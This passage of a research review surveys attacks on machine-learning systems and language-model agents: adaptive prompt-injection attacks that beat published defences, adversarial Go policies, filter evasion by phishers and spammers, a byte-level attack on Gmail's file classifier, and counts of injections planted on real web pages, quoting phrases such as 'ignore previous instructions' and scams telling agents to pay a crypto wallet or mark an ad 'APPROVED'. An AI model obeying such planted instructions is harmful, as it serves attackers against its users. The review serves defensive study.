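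Still, far more attacks got past MetaSecAlign in the adaptive test (96%) than in the test with a fixed list of known injections (2%). The adaptive result came out in October 2025, three months after MetaSecAlign, and showed that the search for a defence was not over. A published defence is therefore poor evidence that D has ended.

People were better attackers than programs. On a selection of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competitors together succeeded every time. With image classifiers, a program that needed little compute could break a defence far more reliably than any person. The need for human attackers makes a language-model defence more expensive to test properly, and many designers have resorted to reusing lists of old jailbreaks. They have mostly not used what image researchers learned about testing defences, which was the most useful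 result of that earlier work. Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language-model defences worse than the testing of image defences was ten years earlier.

### Harder to solve and harder to check

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, expect the next ten years to go no better than the last ten. For a 2026 conference they gave the paper a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, were repeating a view they already held, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

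Failure is harder to define for a chatbot than for an image classifier. A program can check whether a classifier has mislabelled a cat as guacamole, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Even people disagree, and most readers could not tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would produce a working bomb. The image experiments also limited how much an attacker could change a picture. There is no reason to limit prompts in the same way, because a chatbot should not explain how to make a bomb whatever the user types. The defender therefore has to deal with role-play, very long conversations and everything else people think of.

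These changes hurt the defender more than the attacker. In adversarial training, the best-established defence for image classifiers, the developer repeatedly finds the worst inputs within the limit and trains the model on them. This requires a reliable way to find those inputs. Text comes in separate words, which makes gradients much less useful, and as of 2025 skilled people were still finding jailbreaks that programs missed. Developers therefore train against attacks they already know about. Some image defences also have a mathematical guarantee that covers all changes below a given size, but such a guarantee requires a limit on the attacker and a definition of failure.

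Checking whether a defence works has also become harder. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the judge can be wrong or can itself be attacked. Worse, as Rando and colleagues point out, a defence that filters answers with something similar to the judge will score almost perfectly, because it blocks the answers that the judge would have marked as harmful. A defence can also score well by refusing everything. The companies that run the best-known models update them without notice, so a researcher who tries to repeat a result may be testing a different system.

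Carlini has suggested that robustness could turn out to be easier to achieve for text than for images, even if it is harder to check. An attacker can freely adjust about a million numbers in a picture, but a prompt might have a thousand words, each from a fixed vocabulary, so the space of possible inputs is much smaller.

The most important objection the position paper discusses is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attempt, but see little improvement in the worst case. A better average can satisfy a company that wants fewer customers to see offensive text, but it is almost irrelevant if one successful attack could help someone build a weapon. The paper is convincing that progress is hard to measure, but this doesn't establish the stronger claim in its new title, because the field could be making progress that it can't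 measure.

### Does robustness come free with capability?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) called robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", arguing that classifiers with superhuman accuracy could still do worse under attack than any person. If models instead became robust simply by becoming more capable, delaying work on defences would do little harm, since developers are improving capabilities anyway.

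The board game Go is a good test because Go programs are already far better than the best people. The rules are fixed, an attacker can only make legal moves, and everyone agrees on who won, so the difficulties with defining harm don't arise. Even so, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacking program loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges certain ring-shaped groups of stones, a mistake that a novice can easily learn to avoid. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned to beat several superhuman programs in the same way without a computer's help.

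Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing this. The first was KataGo's own. From December 2022 its developer had the program practise on positions that showed the weakness, and it stopped losing to the original attacker altogether. The researchers then trained new attackers. One of them won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Training it took 6% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. (KataGo was examining 512 positions before each move in these games, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.)

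For the second defence, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to resist it. The final version rarely lost to the earlier attackers, but a new attacker won 81% of games against it after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. The third defence used a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of its games to an adapted attacker.

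Having the program examine more positions per move helped in some cases. At 4,096 positions, the attacker that had won 81% of games won only 4%. But a different attacker still won 42% against the same program at 65,536 positions.

The Go experiments also give a rough figure for D. In May 2024, after 17 months of training against one well-known weakness, KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move and still lost 56% of games to an attacker that exploited a larger version of the same ring. But learning to resist any single attacker took relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might eventually solve the problem, if someone can find those attacks with less computing power.

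Size has a similarly mixed effect on language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, mostly on simple tasks such as recognising spam. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time, but the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another about one-fiftieth its size. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

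Training the models on attacks worked much better than enlarging them. Five rounds of it cut the attacker's success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. The researchers then asked who gains when both sides spend more. Write C for the computing power that a defender spends on this training, and A for what an attacker needs in order to succeed 2% of the time. In their results A grew roughly as

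> A ∝ C^s, with s below 1

For example, if s were 0.5, a defender who doubled C would make the attack require only about 1.4 times the resources, so an attacker who also doubled their resources would gain an advantage. This held for every model size tested. But larger models started from a better position, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more resources than defending it.

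*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared versions of one model with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the larger one was much better protected against an attack that needs a lot of computing power. This is probably the best experimental argument for waiting, but it requires extrapolating well beyond the models tested and assumes that attackers will use methods that need that much computing power. The larger version was nearly as vulnerable as the smaller one to an attack that needs little computing power, and most attackers will use that kind if they have the choice.

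Giving models more time to reason can also make them more robust. Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, varied how much computing power two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could use before answering. In one test the model had to solve an arithmetic problem that came with inserted text meant to make it answer 42. In another it looked up a fact on a web page that contained hostile instructions. The more the models reasoned, the less often such attacks worked, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The models had no special training against the attacks. Of the gains in robustness on record, this one came closest to requiring no extra effort, since developers were adding reasoning for other purposes.

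Longer reasoning was not a reliable defence against requests for harmful information. The attacker could often word a request so that the rules did not clearly forbid answering it, and more reasoning doesn't resolve that ambiguity. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same split in open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text), one model ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. Another model refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned.

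Longer reasoning can even hurt if the attacker is able to read it. A model may repeat a secret while working out that it should not reveal it. If each token has a small probability p of giving something away, the probability that a chain of L tokens does so is

> 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has an independent one in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning alone, one model's robustness to prompt injections fell from about 90% to below 20% as the token limit rose. This is serious if the reasoning contains a password and somebody can see it, but it matters less if the attacker needs the model to send an email and the model does not send it.

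### When more training attacks made agents worse

Developers of agents commonly use one program to attack the agent, collect every injection that works, and train the agent to resist them. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found that training on a larger collection often did not produce a safer agent.

The researchers ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. They did the same with Llama-8B, another small model, and used two training methods, reinforcement learning and imitation of good behaviour. The table gives the number of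 tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent. The last column is for the researchers' own attack program.

| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |
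| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported this as agents becoming easier to hijack in three of four tests after training on a larger set of attacks. That is accurate, but the comparison is with agents trained on the smaller set, not with untrained ones, and most of the effect comes from the first row. The other differences between RL-Hammer and PISmith are one or two tasks. On Llama-8B, the two sets were also almost the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 injections. The 40 tasks were also hard, because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model.

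The explanation is still plausible. An attack program that finds a successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, gets rewarded for using it again. PISmith and RL-Hammer include a reward for variety, but it measures wording, so a program can earn it by rephrasing the same trick. An agent trained on thousands of injections can then learn to resist only a few tricks. PIPETTE rewards its attack program for tricks it has not used before. Its collection was the largest, at 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and produced the safest agents, so large collections are not harmful in themselves.

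The complete PIPETTE method, which also has the agent check that each action serves the user's request, cut the success rate of the strongest attack on one 20-billion-parameter model from 92.5% to 10%. The agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. This is much better than earlier results, but it should probably be read with caution, because MetaSecAlign let through at most 12.5% of attacks in the same tests, and Nasr and colleagues had got 96% past it. One important difference between the two sets of tests is that the attackers in the PIPETTE tests used small models and had no instructions tailored to the defence, although they could retry about 250 times and learn from their failures. Nobody knows yet how PIPETTE would do against a team that set out to break it.

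Other designs limit what an injected instruction can do, instead of relying on the model to resist it. CaMeL, from 2025, has one model plan the actions using only the user's request, and a second model, which has no access to tools, read the untrusted email or web page. An injected instruction that fools the second model still can't call a tool. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites its injections to get past each defence, found CaMeL and ROPE the most robust. Both restrict where the details of an action may come from. A detector of malicious text is harder to make robust, because the attacker can keep rewriting the text.

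The restrictions make agents less able to do some tasks. An agent that fixes its plan in advance has trouble with a request such as "do whatever the email from my accountant asks". In the PIPETTE tests, Qwen3-4B with CaMeL finished 37% of users' tasks while under attack, compared with 44% for the same model with no defence and 58% with PIPETTE.

### Too late, or the wrong problem?

This record can be read as evidence that the field started too late, and that reading fits language models reasonably well. Researchers were describing prompt injection by 2022, but most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke date from 2024 or 2025, by which time companies were already selling the products that needed them. If a defence takes ten years to find, researchers should have begun around 2012.

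Research on defending image classifiers against adversarial attacks grew quickly after 2013, without pressure from criminal attacks. By 2024, thousands of papers had not produced a defence that a developer could install and forget about. More years of the same work would probably not have helped much, because the defences' scores had stopped rising.

The other reading is that the field worked on the wrong problem. Carlini partly accepts this, saying the problem may have been too hard because it gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and control over every pixel. Few real attackers have either. Rando and colleagues defend artificial problems like this one, and would like to see more of them, because researchers can at least measure their progress. They also doubt that anyone who fails at a simple, well-defined problem will succeed at a vague one.

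The Go results count against a simple version of this second reading. The attacks on KataGo were realistic, a person could carry them out, and the problem was well defined, yet the defences still failed, so choosing a better problem would not have been enough. The failed defences for images, Go and language models all tried to make a neural network give the right output for any input an opponent might choose, which seems to be very hard however one sets up the problem.

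If so, researchers put too much effort into the model and too little into the system around it. CaMeL appeared about three years after the first descriptions of prompt injection, but its central idea, keeping untrusted data away from the part of a system that issues commands, is much older than language models. Researchers could have worked on it sooner, without waiting for ten years of results on image classifiers. For a new kind of agent, a D of about three years looks reasonable for a partial defence that limits what the agent can do, but there is no figure to use for a plan that depends on a fully robust model. Jailbreaks are harder to defend against because the attacker is the user, and a system can't keep a chatbot from reading its user's request.

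## Observations of deployed classifiers: what attackers of filters do

Spammers padded their messages with harmless words, a trick that became known as the "good word" attack after Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek analysed it in 2005. They also moved their advertisements into pictures, where text-only filters could not read them. When filters began to use optical character recognition, software that turns a picture of words into text, spammers blurred and distorted the words until the software misread them. A spammer could do all this by trial and error, without knowing the filter's parameters.

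Attackers were already trying to evade filters before deep learning, and they often succeeded. It is much less clear whether they have since adopted the methods in research papers, such as using a model's gradients to craft inputs. If they haven't, defences against those methods prepare for future attackers, even though filters are under attack now.

### A month of phishing pages

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct attempt to find out what attackers of deployed classifiers do. The team included academics and people from Meta, Norton's research group and an AI security company. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned 2 reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. These counts are weak evidence of how common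 attacks are, because an attack is reported only if someone notices it and wants to publicise it.

The team then asked a large security company for the logs of its commercial phishing detector. A phishing page imitates a real company's website to collect passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers, which look for things like a copied logo or a login form, and it passes pages it can't classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, and its uncertain cases included 9,174 connected with the 40 most imitated websites. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these screenshots before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others were hard to classify for more ordinary reasons, such as a logo that was missing from the detector's training data.

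The phishers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, sometimes several on the same page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages and cropped something on 20, and the logo was blurry on 23. On another 16, they left out the company's name. One page asked for a "Passwrd", presumably to get past a program looking for the correct spelling. Phishers had been using tricks like these against character recognition for decades, and nothing on the pages suggested that anyone had used gradients to make them.

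The sample of 9,174 pages excludes any that the detector confidently passed, because no analyst saw them. Attackers who follow a gradient often aim for a confident wrong answer, as Biggio's group did with PDF files in 2013. The study therefore shows what half-successful evasion looked like at one company in one month, and the most successful attacks may have looked different.

Even someone who has a phishing page usually can't prove how the attacker made it. Apruzzese and colleagues say that the only way to be certain is to ask the attacker, and they concede at the end that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet". They rely instead on an economic argument, which is probably better evidence than the sample. Blurring a logo takes seconds and often works, so a phisher has little reason to do anything harder.

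### Four layers at Facebook

A spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked on the problem at Meta. Research papers often describe instead a spammer who submits a post to a classifier, sees whether it gets through, and adjusts it.

The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, so it blocks anyone who submits hundreds of test posts in a short time. The access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen. The activity layer checks behaviour, such as how fast an account posts and whom it contacts. Only the last, the application layer, examines content for violations such as nudity or hate speech, and this is where Facebook uses the kind of classifier attacked in most papers.

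A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may delete the post, ban the account, require the user to solve a puzzle that is hard for bots, or do nothing for a while. The same post can get different responses at different times. The layers also share information. For example, an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower limit on how often it can post.

Most of the protection comes from the economics of spam. A single spam post earns very little, because few people buy the fake Ray-Bans it advertises, so a spammer has to post in bulk, and the earlier layers detect bulk posting. Someone who patiently imitated an ordinary user could get through but would make little money. This reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who needs to succeed only once, such as a spy sending malware to one official.

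### What an evasion costs

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries it sends to the target. A 2021 contest shows how misleading this can be. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the pages' code, without changing how they looked, until seven detectors each gave them a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded on every page against every detector, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had used.

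| Place | Queries | Finished on | How the team worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 42 | Two Kaspersky researchers with detailed knowledge of web pages |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 41 | Not published |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 12 | One person with similar knowledge |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 42 | Probably an automated search |

The winners used the fewest queries, but the person in third place had finished a month earlier, working alone. The winners said they had considered training a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw a rival's low count on the public leaderboard. The team in fourth place sent about 31 times as many queries as the winners but probably did the least work by hand. A criminal who can query a detector freely might well prefer the fourth-place team's method, but it would set off the first layer of a system like Facebook's.

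In a malware contest the year before, entrants first built detectors and then attacked them. The winning detector had a layer designed to detect attackers probing it, and it stopped 77% of the malware submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector, mainly by hiding each malicious program inside another program. They wrote that more complex methods existed but they hadn't needed them.

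In July 2022, Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples were not a first priority there. Konstantin Berlin, who led the team, added that plenty of more common attacks already got past detection, so "why prioritize this one?" Berlin thought a criminal could easily compute an adversarial example but would find it hard to build a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognizable pattern in common. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale.

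Battista Biggio, whose early work on evasion dealt with malicious files, replied that the research was meant to show that some detectors do not learn what people think they learn, and had never aimed to beat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both sides were right but had different attackers in mind. They thought Sophos was worried about bulk attacks, while the papers mostly dealt with a subtle attacker with a single target.

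Most of the papers also studied other systems. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% experimented on images and 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% tested a real system, and 27% never mentioned costs. One would expect more interest in real attackers at security conferences than at machine-learning conferences.

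### Protecting the system around the model

If attackers get in by simple tricks and have to pass several layers, a company may gain more by improving the layers than by making its model robust. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reached this view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) after attacking machine-learning systems at Microsoft that had millions of users. They had full access to the code and the models. Many of the weaknesses they found came from the way ordinary code combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate does not fix them. For example, one model might fail to reject an invalid input, and the next would then act on data it was not designed for.

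Even with full knowledge of a system, Evtimov and colleagues seldom attacked it successfully on the first try, so they suggest cutting off users who submit several bad inputs in a row. They also found that objects built to fool a camera worked in some frames of a video and not in others, so a label that keeps changing could be a sign of an attack. They found simple attacks more likely than adversarial examples and "just as hard to defend against".

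Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, blame the field's standards for its neglect of the surrounding system. Reviewers reject a defence if an attacker with unlimited access could beat it, but they accept attacks that make very generous assumptions about the attacker. In one 2023 paper, a doctor or nurse deceives a model that looks for improper access to patient records. Even the weaker version of the attack required accurate knowledge of 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140 entries. Someone in the hospital's IT department might have the whole log, but could probably bypass the model altogether.

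They also tested a simple defence that doesn't change the model. An attacker without access to the parameters has to send many nearly identical pictures to find out which changes help. In 100 trials against a model with adversarial training, a standard attack of this kind always succeeded, after about 72 queries on average. The researchers then added a detector that stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new one closely resembled an old one. With the detector in place, the attack succeeded in 13 trials. An attacker could get around the detector by mixing in harmless queries, and with more than 35 rounds of them between attempts, the success rate returned to almost 100%. This takes longer, and the attacker has to guess how many queries the detector stores. The detector is also useless if the attacker has a copy of the model, because the defender then never sees the queries.

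### When a robust model is worth its cost

The argument is clearest when somebody puts prices on it, as Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, do. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy a company gives up by using a robust one, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs n and a successful attack costs a. Assume that attacks on the ordinary model always succeed, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having if

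> a × p × (A − z) > n × (1 − p) × z

The left side is what the company saves when attacks fail, and the right side is the cost of the extra ordinary mistakes. If a and n are equal, the condition becomes z < p × A. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate. Training it can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model.

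That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed costs. Raff and colleagues note that a successful attack can cost far more than an ordinary mistake, as when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not return the money. If it costs ten times as much, the company in the example can give up about 8.7 points of accuracy instead of 0.95. But the formula overstates the value of robust models, because adaptive attacks have beaten most of the defences researchers have tested. A company also needs to know p, and few do. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, which at least puts an upper limit on p.

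They then examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Only one involved criminals stealing money by deceiving a model. Fraudsters in China used other people's photographs to pass the tax system's facial recognition and obtained $77 million with false invoices. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the fraudsters animated the photographs with a deepfake app and fed the videos to the software through a modified phone, bypassing the camera. The system apparently let them try as often as they liked. Raff and colleagues would have required fingerprints or registration in person. A more robust face classifier might not have helped much against a convincing video of the right face.

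In another case, researchers found that Proofpoint, an email security company, was putting its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it checked. They sent many emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores, and used the copy to design messages that the original would pass. Eykholt and colleagues treat this mainly as a data leak. Raff and colleagues thought the risk was low because the rest of Proofpoint's system still worked.

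Researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance and found a list of approved programs that it used to avoid false alarms. They copied strings from those programs into malware, and Cylance then passed the malware as harmless. This was the good word attack that Lowd and Meek had described some fourteen years earlier. Since anyone could install Cylance and study it, the company could not rely on limiting queries or hiding the model. Raff and colleagues considered a more robust model one of the few workable remedies. They found robust models most useful when users receive the model as part of a product or when somebody has already stolen it.

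### Why the record may not last

The evidence so far comes from what defenders have noticed. When an evasion succeeds completely, the filter records the input as harmless. Some gradient attacks could therefore have succeeded even though none are known, but a large campaign would probably have come to light through its victims.

Attackers may also change their methods. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They want every company to plan for robustness in the long term, and treat it as a priority now for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. If they are right, T, the time until attackers arrive, depends partly on the defenders, because attackers will turn to the model sooner if the easier routes are closed. Berlin's argument could also weaken,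 because it assumes that building a good attack tool takes expensive engineering, and AI that writes code makes engineering cheaper.

The published version of the paper, from 2025, is more careful about whom the advice is for. Raff and colleagues say that their ratings describe an average company, and that an attack they call impractical may be realistic against a particular target. A low average risk is therefore little reassurance for a company with an unusually determined enemy or a model that anyone can download.

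### Thirteen bytes in Gmail

To save time, Gmail identifies each attachment's file type and runs only the malware scanners for that type, such as a PDF scanner for PDFs. One of the tools it uses to identify the type is Magika, a small neural network that Google has released for anyone to download. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. An attacker who can make Magika misclassify a malicious PDF as another file type may never have to get it past the PDF scanner.

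In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), a team from Google and Google DeepMind attacked Magika, Gmail's file-type classifier, with the Gmail team's permission. The team included Carlini, who had been urging colleagues to do this kind of work on real systems. Google had published the same parameters that Gmail used, so the researchers could compute gradients directly. They adapted a method developed by others to find chatbot jailbreaks, and restricted it to bytes that can change without breaking the file, such as comments. Altering 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time across seven common file types.

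The attack on Gmail as a whole took more steps. Gmail also checks file names, and it sent files ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner however Magika classified them. The researchers had to remove the ending, get past an older file-type checker, and start with a malicious PDF that common antivirus products did not recognise. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they owned. It still opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the victim might have to restore the ending first. The 90% success rate therefore applies to one component, and the evidence that the attack works on the complete system is a single demonstration.

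Even so, the study weakens the claim that gradients are never the practical choice. The usual alternative is to disguise malware well enough to fool a specialised scanner, which is laborious, and a standard gradient method offered a way around the scanner. As evidence about present threats, the study shows that researchers can exploit the weakness in a deployed product, but not that any criminal has done so.

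Nasr and colleagues tried to protect the file-type classifier Magika with adversarial training, but training against changes of up to 15 bytes cut its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%. Keeping a separately trained private copy of the model helped more at first. Attacks that were designed on the public copy and changed 10 bytes worked against the private copy 35% of the time, but an attacker could raise that rate again by training more substitute models and fooling them all at once.

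The most effective defence was a secret key. One round of AES, an encryption standard, uses the key to scramble each file's bytes before the private model sees them. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes, while an attacker's substitute models, trained without the key, learn a different scrambling. Attacks using 512 substitutes and altering 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has installed it in Gmail. It removes the advantage that attackers got from the public release, which was enough to make a useful difference for this one small component. The neural network is still not robust, since anyone who gets the key or can send enough queries may fool it.

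### Detectors that outsiders cannot see

Network intrusion detectors watch the traffic on an organisation's network and alert its staff to anything suspicious. They face determined attackers, as Gmail does, but reveal much less about their decisions. An attacker can send a file to their own Gmail account and see whether it arrives, but someone probing a company's network usually can't see whether an alarm went off. Attacks that learn from the detector's decisions don't work if the attacker never sees them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) gives this lack of feedback as one of the main reasons for judging evasion attacks on these detectors impractical.

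The attacker also has to change real traffic. A detector classifies traffic using features calculated from packets, such as the length of the longest packet. Many papers alter these features directly, which an outsider cannot do. A real attacker would have to lengthen an actual packet without breaking the attack, and hope that the change has the intended effect on the features after processing. Without feedback from the detector, the attacker can only alter the traffic at random, which gives inconsistent results, or train a substitute detector on similar data and hope that what fools it also fools the real one.

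Even a good substitute may soon be out of date. Operators retrain their detectors regularly because normal traffic changes. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, this retraining made gradient-based attacks less effective, even though the new training data included no such attacks. Goodfellow proposed in 2019 that defenders use models that keep changing after release, and routine retraining may already give intrusion detectors some of that benefit. But the experiments tested gradient-based attacks, so they don't show how much retraining helps against an intruder who varies the traffic until it evades detection.

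## Observations of the web and of agents: prompt injection by real attackers

Indirect prompt injection is easier to observe than malware that gets past a filter, which may leave no sign. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page has to leave them there until an AI system reads the page, and anyone can search for them in the meantime.

In 2026, several teams looked for prompt injections by real attackers and found much the same things, mostly pranks, self-promotion and messages to scrapers (programs that copy websites), along with a few attempts at theft. Yet some teams announced that attackers were already exploiting AI agents, while others thought the serious attacks were still to come.

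### Counting injections on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), by a mostly academic team, gives the most detailed count. The team searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Searching for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" produced 27,860 matches. Many of these were tutorials or news stories about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, some of them in groups, and kept 12,075 on 9,676 pages. About one page in 124,000 had an injection that this method could find.

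The team got another 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two catalogues of servers connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387. These additions don't indicate how common injections are, because the team retrieved only entries that matched its search phrases.

Few of the injections came from outsiders tampering with someone else's website. On Common Crawl, site operators had placed 81% of them on their own sites. Another 18% were in material posted on platforms, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and similar posts. The most common injection, with 3,504 copies, was a command for the AI system to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, which would spoil a scraper's data. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, for instance through a request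 that any AI include a certain word in its reply.

Only 13 were attempts to steal information, of which nine targeted the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and four targeted secrets. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database's table of users.

It is debatable whether a publisher who writes "Do not train on this content" is attacking anyone. The person using the AI system may get a worse answer, but the publisher has an understandable reason and takes nothing from that person. The total of 15,387 measures how often people address AI systems through web pages, and only a small part of it involves crime.

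Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the same pages, and 66% of those with a copy from a year before already had the injection. This doesn't give a growth rate, because the sample excludes pages whose injections were removed before October 2025.

The team then tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise web pages containing 100 different injections, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 trials. Small models given plain text did so most often, in 8% of trials, while commercial models with private weights did so in 5 of 800. Some of the apparent resistance was due to errors, which ended 26% of the trials in which models received the server's full response, mostly because the text was too long. In six trials, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

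These rates describe the typical injection on the web, which somebody probably copied without testing. They also come from summarising tasks, where the worst outcome is a bad summary. Khodayari and colleagues did not test agents with tools, which they say could be either more or less susceptible.

*AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes Google's search of the same archive, using monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. A program looked for known phrases, Google's Gemini model classified each match by purpose, and people checked the results. Most of the prompt injections were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. One website tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading.

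Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, though the example it gave was a website owner's experiment. It found some commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but thought they were unlikely to work. Security researchers had published much better data-stealing prompts in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them and concluded that attackers had not yet put this research to use on a large scale.

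When Google repeated the scan on several snapshots, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year. But Google published no counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the increase was a few web pages or a few thousand. If the November figure had been 13, like Khodayari's count of attempted thefts, four more cases would have raised it by about that much.

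Both studies miss many of the same attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, and it contains no emails, calendar invitations or private documents. A crawl can also miss injections that a website shows only to AI agents. Someone who wants to rob a particular company would probably send its assistant an email, so pranks are likely to make up a larger share of injections on public web pages than of injections overall. The change from November to February may be more informative than the mix of pranks and serious attacks, since these gaps were presumably much the same in both months.

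### Reports from companies that sell defences

Security companies have found attackers with clearer motives. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on the company's own telemetry. It lists 22 techniques for writing and hiding injections, such as shrinking text until it is invisible, or encoding it so that the page's code decodes it only after the page loads.

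Unit 42's main case is a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The scammer hid 24 injections in the web page, aimed at any AI system that reviews advertisements. In the injected text, the scammer claimed that a compliance team had already approved the content and repeated the word "APPROVED". The scammer also labelled the attempts in the code, starting with "Layer 1". The scammer evidently meant the attack to work, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad reviewer in use.

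Forcepoint, another security company, found injections aimed at agents that can make payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one that contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions, and another that steered agents to a donation link. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues had also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections they found, but they did not think it showed coordination. Templates can also spread because people copy jokes. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

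By July 2026 Zscaler, which sells security services, had also tested models against live scams. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that the company had found. In one, a website posed as the documentation of a Python software library and told coding agents to fix an error by sending $3 to a cryptocurrency wallet for a licence key. Zscaler sent its own agent to the website with 26 different models, and 4 of them paid.

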